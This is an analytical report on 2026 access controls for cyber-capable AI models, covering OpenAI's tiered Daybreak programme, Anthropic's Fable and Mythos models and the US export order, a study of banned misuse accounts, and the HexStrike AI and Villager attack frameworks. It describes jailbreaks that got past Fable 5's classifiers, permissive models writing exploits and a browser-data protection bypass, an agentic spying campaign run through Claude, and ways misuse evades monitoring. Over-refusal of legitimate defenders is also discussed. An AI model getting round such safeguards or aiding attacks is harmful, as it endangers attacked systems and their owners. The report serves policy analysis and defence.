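Companies that run testing platforms such as NodeZero know which systems a customer wants to attack, even if they can't always tell who owns them. A company that provides a general AI model often sees only the request. Since February 2026, OpenAI has tried to make up for this with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which it verifies users and relaxes its models' restrictions for those it approves.

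### Why refusals were not enough

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and runs safeguard classifiers. Both measures also block legitimate work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading AI models.

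Under Trusted Access, the answer to a request depends partly on who sends it. OpenAI had reason to hurry because it expected other companies to release capable models soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called this period "a defender's window".

### From one check to several tiers

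In the February pilot, individuals who completed an automated identity check got fewer refusals. OpenAI invited a small number of organisations to use more permissive models.

On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers, described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a "cyber-permissive" version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps in examining suspected malware. At first, OpenAI gave it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this plan with Anthropic's, which gave the company's strongest model to only about 40 organisations.

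GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differed by level of access. When a user asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit but wouldn't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack as well. OpenAI said this first preview was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. An improved version went to about 30 partners in June, according to CyberMaterial.

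OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, along with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI measured how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue raised the figure only slightly because it removed the classifiers but left the model's own refusals in place. The test contained only requests near the limit, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

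OpenAI's specialised security models were not always more skilled than its general ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because it wrote shorter reports. By November, the restricted GPT-6 Cyber outperformed the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many. The highest tier therefore now controls access to a model that is more skilled as well as less likely to refuse.

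### What "Daybreak" refers to

OpenAI has used the name Daybreak for more than one thing. In June, it described Trusted Access as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak". Daybreak then meant the wider set of products, and Trusted Access controlled who could use the sensitive parts. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists the other parts as GPT-5.5-Cyber, the code-checking agent Codex Security, a project to fix open-source software, and a programme for security companies that build OpenAI's models into their products.

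In August OpenAI extended the Daybreak name to its access tiers, and for a time its help pages treated "Daybreak Access" and Trusted Access for Cyber as the same programme. By the end of November, OpenAI was again describing Daybreak as a product suite and calling the approval scheme "Daybreak Trusted Access". Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Daybreak Red Team, a tool for automated penetration tests, on 12 November. This product is separate from the access level called Daybreak Red.

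At the start of December 2026, the tiers worked like this:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
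| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using it, but OpenAI will remove it from its programming interface on 1 February 2027.

Blue users generally don't get fewer refusals on the newest models, probably because of those models' cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in this area. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Blue users who want fewer refusals have to choose a different model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

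### How people and companies apply

An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI sets out these steps:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, signs in to a dedicated page.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. They need two secure ways to sign in, and at least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another device.
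3. They complete an identity check.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval.

The person who controls a company's OpenAI account applies for Blue or asks an OpenAI representative about Red. The verification firm Persona may check the business before OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. The application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for information about the professional use case and whether the work is for a government. OpenAI acknowledges in the form that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

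*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide for companies, explains that approval alone does not give staff access. An administrator must switch access on for particular staff or projects, and employees who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a ChatGPT login must also turn Daybreak on before making a request. These steps make a company less likely to open a permissive model to everyone by accident. Red customers must make staff log in through the company's central sign-on system. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests through the programming interface must normally come from internet addresses on an approved list.

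### What approved users still may not do

In February OpenAI banned approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. In May it said its safeguards would still block password theft, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding inside a network.

The models can't enforce all of this. In an example OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a program that gets around a Mac's protection for stored browser data, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the same request. A tester and a thief could both use such a program, so at the highest tier the ban on theft depends partly on the user keeping a promise. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy addresses such cases by forbidding dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given.

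Customers also may not resell access, pass other people's requests through it, or build it into a product. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but its guide for companies excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. A company that sells network testing to other firms would therefore probably need the separate partner programme, even if every client had signed an agreement authorising the tests.

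### Where OpenAI cannot see the traffic

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests and answers for up to 30 days so that it can investigate abuse. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the content after processing a request. Banks and hospitals may need this to protect confidential data, but it would also help an attacker hide misuse.

In April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models under zero data retention and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, without stored content, the company's systems checked each interaction separately. Some attacks are visible only when several harmless-looking requests are read together.

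OpenAI's solution is Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, which stay in storage that the customer controls or that OpenAI encrypts with the customer's keys. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but can't read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted that Anthropic instead required business users of its strongest models to accept 30 days of retention. OpenAI's method is better for privacy, but its staff may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing the requests. Customers can share their requests when they appeal, but those who misused the model have little reason to do so.

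By late November, OpenAI generally required Private Safety Processing for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention. It may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, customers approved by OpenAI can use GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access or GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access. According to its help pages, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only through its own services.

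### Who counted the benefits

In April OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. News reports repeated these numbers, which describe an expansion under way rather than a count of approved users. In its main announcements from February to August, OpenAI didn't say how many people applied, how many it rejected, or how many accounts it closed for misuse.

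OpenAI also said that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 flaws of critical or high severity. OpenAI counted these itself and didn't explain what "contributed" means. We also can't credit the fixes to identity checks, because Codex Security is a separate product that entered private testing about four months before Trusted Access began, and OpenAI had given free scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figure is stronger evidence that AI can help defenders than it is that OpenAI needed to verify them.

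Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish his comment, so it isn't a representative sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many flaws NATO fixed.

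### An invented example of vetting

The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published error rates. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 |
| Approved | 10 | 9,405 |
| Rejected | 90 | 495 |

Vetting works well here by one measure, since only about one approved user in 940 is an attacker, compared with one applicant in 100. But 85% of the people it rejects are honest, because honest applicants so outnumber attackers that wrongly rejecting a small share of them excludes more people than there are attackers.

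Stricter checks may not be worthwhile. If OpenAI stopped 95% of attackers but wrongly rejected 15% of defenders, it would keep out five more attackers and 990 more defenders. Whether this would improve security depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the model, what the rejected defenders would have fixed, and what the attackers would use instead, since some could turn to an open-weight model.

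Suppose OpenAI also monitors approved users. At the end of each month, it identifies and suspends half of the attackers who still have access, and wrongly suspends one defender in 1,000. After the first month, five attackers and about nine defenders lose access. Over a year, the ten attackers have a combined total of about 20 months of access, compared with 120 without monitoring. This reduction would let OpenAI approve some doubtful applicants whom it might otherwise reject.

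Mistakes make up a larger share of suspensions over time, though. By the fourth month, monitoring catches less than one attacker on average and still suspends nine defenders, so nearly everyone it suspends is innocent. A quick appeal then matters more than it did at the start. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk, which is a milder option than suspension. A defender flagged by mistake would lose some help but keep the account.

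This arithmetic understates the problem, because rejected attackers can try again under another name. If all 90 did so once and faced the same odds, another nine would get in, nearly doubling the total. Revoking an account also doesn't take back what the user has already received, so an attacker who obtains a working exploit on the first day can keep using it.

### Identity and permission

Verifying a user's identity doesn't prove that a server's owner has agreed to a test. In OpenAI's demonstration from May, the user gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the name of a live server, and the published exchange includes no evidence of the owner's consent. AWS, by contrast, makes customers prove that they control a website before its agents attack it.

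OpenAI could require the same proof for attacks on live systems. The proof would be less useful for research on software, because anyone can study a copy of Firefox on their own computer without asking permission. If they find a flaw, an exploit for it may work on millions of other computers. Checking ownership at the start would not distinguish a researcher who reports the flaw from a criminal who uses it.

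OpenAI has acknowledged that wider access requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Part of its response is to train the model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes one that stays within the scope researchers set. This should help prevent an agent from moving from a client's network into a supplier's, but a dishonest user can set a false scope. OpenAI also encourages customers to use a review mode in Codex that checks actions needing extra permissions and can block destructive ones.

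Some of the responsibility falls on the approved company. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a vendor's approval doesn't mean a business is ready to use such a model. A company with poor internal controls could pass OpenAI's checks and still let an employee point the model at the wrong target.

### Stolen and resold accounts

A criminal who can't pass an identity check might take over the account of someone who has. OpenAI's main defence for individuals is the physical security key. The account no longer accepts passwords, so a stolen one is useless, and a thief can't copy the key remotely. Account recovery takes at least 48 hours after the user enters a valid recovery key, which gives the real owner some time to notice. In August OpenAI announced that it would require these keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

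The key offers much less protection if its owner cooperates with an attacker. The owner could hand it over or enter the attacker's requests, and OpenAI would see a properly verified user. If OpenAI finds out, its ban on resale lets it close the account. For companies using GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved internet addresses makes a stolen credential harder to use elsewhere, but Conti got its Cobalt Strike licence through a legitimate company that was willing to help. OpenAI's best chance of noticing such an arrangement is to spot a change in the account's requests, which is another reason it needs to see patterns across them.

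### Who is left out

Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore apply for Blue but not for the models that help most with exploits. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent programmers who maintain the open-source software their products depend on remain exposed. Those programmers may also receive a large number of reports about flaws that other people's models have found.

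OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve people where it is unavailable, even if they can pay. Where it is available, the cost of a paid plan and a security key will burden a researcher in a poor country more than one in the United States.

The identity checks also fail some people who should apparently pass. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Alenezi reports being unable to pass the passport check despite being a certified researcher who looks for flaws with companies' permission. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports losing access after more than a month because of a technical fault, then failing a new check. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has admitted that a verification error led it to remove some individuals' Blue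 access, and it told them that reapplying might not restore it.

OpenAI addresses cost with subsidies. In February it committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Open-source maintainers and nonprofits can also apply for credits. This is substantial help for a hospital or water company that couldn't otherwise pay, but it doesn't help a researcher in an unsupported region, and a maintainer working alone still can't apply for Red.

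### Who decides who is a defender

OpenAI has known about this objection from early on. In April it said it did not think it should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted to use clear, objective criteria and automate more of the process. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers".

An automated identity check for Blue comes fairly close to that aim. The higher tiers rely much more on judgement. OpenAI considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen the broader security community, and it chose the first users of GPT-6 Cyber from among its Red customers. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access, but a small company may still find it hard to show that its work benefits the wider community, even if its need for protection is just as great.

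An applicant who thinks OpenAI rejected them by mistake may be able to repeat the verification, but support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. GitHub, by comparison, tells the owners of restricted projects what it has done and lets them appeal. Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters would study any detailed account of the checks. OpenAI could still publish how many applicants it rejects in each country and how many of those decisions it later reverses.

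## Anthropic's restricted models and the US export order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released its strongest model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Three days later the US government restricted both under export law, and Anthropic withdrew them from every customer.

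### One model, two products

Anthropic had started in April by giving companies that defend networks or maintain critical software access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before criminals had an equally capable model. About 40 organisations had access at first. When Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic let all Mythos Preview users switch to it at less than half the price. It planned to add more partners in consultation with the US government, and eventually to let security organisations apply.

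Users of either product had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, even if they reached the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on them and to log every time an employee viewed them.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user receives a notice. This is milder than a refusal, although Opus 4.8 also has cyber restrictions. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk.

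According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, may therefore unlock only something harmless, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. The company worries more about a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a particular dangerous ability, and most about a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them.

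Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another partner sent the model harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

Legitimate users noticed the safety margin immediately. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Anthropic said the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But if security work made up 2% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt all of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

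### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

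The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving those two groups, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

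Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

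Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. That is a strange basis for an order that also covered civilians in Canada, and Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

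### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the government can control the models, it isn't clear that letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it. Commerce has generally treated access to hosted software as a service rather than an export. A Fable 5 user sends a request and gets a reply but never receives the model's files. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology under the rules, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

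Commerce might reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Claude's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. Compiled programs can also be reverse-engineered to recover some of their source code, yet the rules don't treat giving one to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build intrusion software might qualify. But Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, so it also covered their harmless answers.

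Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, challenging the idea that access to a hosted model counts as a release. If Commerce can treat the use of a hosted model as an export, it could probably require licences for hosted testing products too. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were already worried about how far the government would go.

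### How the government lifted it

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the statute it cited.

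Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June by allowing a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies received access. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could check a list of named organisations more easily than the general public.

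On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to DW, Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

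Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments the same day, without deadlines. The company promised to give government evaluators early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations the government had approved, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials about other partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos even after it stopped requiring a licence.

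### Whether anyone explained the reasons

On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. By 30 June, Anthropic had given a fuller account, saying that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software flaws and one demonstration exploit. Zafar's headline on 1 July still described the controls as ones that Commerce "never explained".

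In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, gave the government's account to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that a member asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments.

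These accounts can all be true. Officials gave a general reason a month later, and the Amazon report may have prompted their evaluation. But Kessler's answer fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong, but not strong enough for a model this capable.

The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. A published assessment could have resolved or at least reduced that suspicion.

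### The order as a control

Anthropic shut down two models within hours of the order, whereas Fortra and several police forces spent years removing cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and never got them all. Anthropic could act quickly because the models ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled, so there were no stray copies to find. The same order would have achieved little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

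Nationality, though, is a poor way to tell attackers from defenders. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team lost it. In practice everyone lost access, and Axios reported uncertainty in the industry and damage to the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, but they may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name.

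How much harm the order prevented depends on how much the jailbreak offered an attacker. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration exploit. If these findings are correct, the order denied attackers very little, because those other models stayed online. Anthropic had an interest in this result, so the similar comparison that the four House members had requested from Commerce would have been a useful check.

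Supporters can make a better case for the order as a warning. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the scheme. That gives developers a reason to cooperate but makes the scheme much less voluntary. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but said he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

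Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. He expected more rules on model releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

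Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases.

Nobody had an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

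- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different attack tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people can find the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first point. Companies could use a scale like this to predict what might lead to a recall, if the government accepted it and someone other than the developer did the scoring.

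### The cost of the broader classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

Fable 5's block hinders defenders in particular, because a security flaw is often an ordinary programming mistake. A programmer who asks for help with a crash may be fixing a hole that an intruder could use, and Fable 5 now routes some of these requests to a weaker model. An attacker who meets the same block can switch to one of the models that Anthropic says could do what the report described. The block makes more sense as protection against a later jailbreak that unlocks abilities only Mythos-class models have, but there is no public figure for how much protection it adds.

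### Access by November 2026

Security professionals whose work triggers the classifiers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser limits. In July the programme was free but covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Applicants had to let Anthropic retain their data, so a tester whose clients forbid any retention would have had to give up either those clients or the programme.

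In August Anthropic found a way to offer Mythos 5 more widely without letting people give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a customer of Claude Security, the company's code-checking product, selects code and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit, and a person must approve each fix. Security companies were to build Mythos into their own products in a similar way.

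This removes much of the risk that a user will steer the model towards an attack. Some risk remains, because a list of serious flaws in somebody else's code is valuable to an intruder. Anthropic says the product is for code that customers own, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

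From 6 October the verification programme had three tiers and included Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). Applicants need a paid plan or a billing account, or can apply through a linked cloud platform. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of limits. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the cyber programme or a similar one for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

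The routes that Anthropic set out between August and November were these:

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anyone | The full model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals and organisations that Anthropic approves | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, and access to Mythos, depending on the tier |
| Project Glasswing | Defenders of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements | Direct access to Mythos |
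| Claude Security | Companies on an Enterprise plan | Flaws and suggested fixes from a Mythos scan, without direct access |

The biggest change since June is that organisations can now request access to Mythos without an invitation. As with OpenAI's tiers, approval doesn't show that a server's owner has agreed to a test.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The study omits other accounts banned for the same reason because they lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

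Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that a user who built working malware would score highly even if nobody had found a victim. The scores measure how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

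Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% had Claude work on malware. Only 54 of the 832 users, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The high-risk users stood out for using Claude to do hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into.

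Several things investigators usually look at were much less informative. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no more informative than technical skill. Whether someone used the chat window, the programming interface or the coding agent Claude Code made no significant difference.

The user with the maximum score of 100 ran a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This user employed 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users employed at least as many. The difference was a harness that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself, while a person chose the strategy and directed the final theft of data. A provider that judges each request separately could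 easily miss this.

Some of these findings may come from how Guru and colleagues built the score. They gave the most weight to hands-on techniques such as lateral movement, which makes it less surprising that people who used those techniques scored highly. They checked for a similar problem with technical skill, and removing skill from the score left the ranking almost unchanged. But Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, and errors in those grades would make skill look less important than it is.

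The sample is a larger problem because it contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If skilled attackers are better at hiding, the study is missing many of them, and skill may matter more among attackers in general than it does in this sample. The study also can't show what share of malicious users Anthropic catches, or how many attackers use other companies' models or open-weight ones.

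It also has no comparison group of honest users. Professional testers move between machines during authorised tests too, so lateral movement may help rank attackers but not distinguish them from testers. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to techniques associated with high scores, and it sends defenders with legitimate dual-use work to the verification programme. Without figures on honest users, outsiders can't tell how often the new classifiers block them.

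The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Because the score depends partly on how much the model could help, a more capable Claude might also have raised it even if the users had not changed. The data end in March 2026, four months before reports of a criminal penetration-testing platform built on Claude.

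## HexStrike AI and Villager: the first warnings of misuse in 2025

HexStrike AI and Villager are free attack frameworks that drew wide attention in September 2025, when security companies warned that criminals were using them or soon would. The frameworks' makers did not check who used them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can at least see which accounts use their models. Outsiders therefore had to judge the warnings on indirect evidence, much of it weak.

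### What the two tools do

HexStrike AI is an open-source harness that connects AI models to more than 150 existing security programs. It can turn a user's vague instruction into a sequence of steps for those programs. The Hacker News reported that its website presents it as a tool for authorised tests, hacking competitions, and programmes that pay outside researchers to find flaws. The project's own description lists dozens of AI agents, and the rest are tools that testers already had. The security company Check Point described them all as AI agents, which makes HexStrike AI sound newer than it is.

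The Chinese group Cyberspike released Villager on 23 July 2025 through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library from which programmers install code. Regalado and Rousseau (2025) analysed it in *Cyberspike Villager* for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. Villager combines DeepSeek's models with Kali Linux, a standard collection of security testing programs. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and Villager divides it into smaller tasks, runs some at the same time, and makes a new plan if one fails.

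Cyberspike presented its software as a red-team product, meaning one for testers who imitate real attackers, but some of the design raises doubts about that. Villager runs its tools in temporary, isolated software environments called containers, which erase themselves and their logs after 24 hours. Regalado and Rousseau see this as a way to frustrate investigators. However, ordinary software also uses disposable containers, and Villager gives its operator a detailed log of each task, which an honest tester would need for the report.

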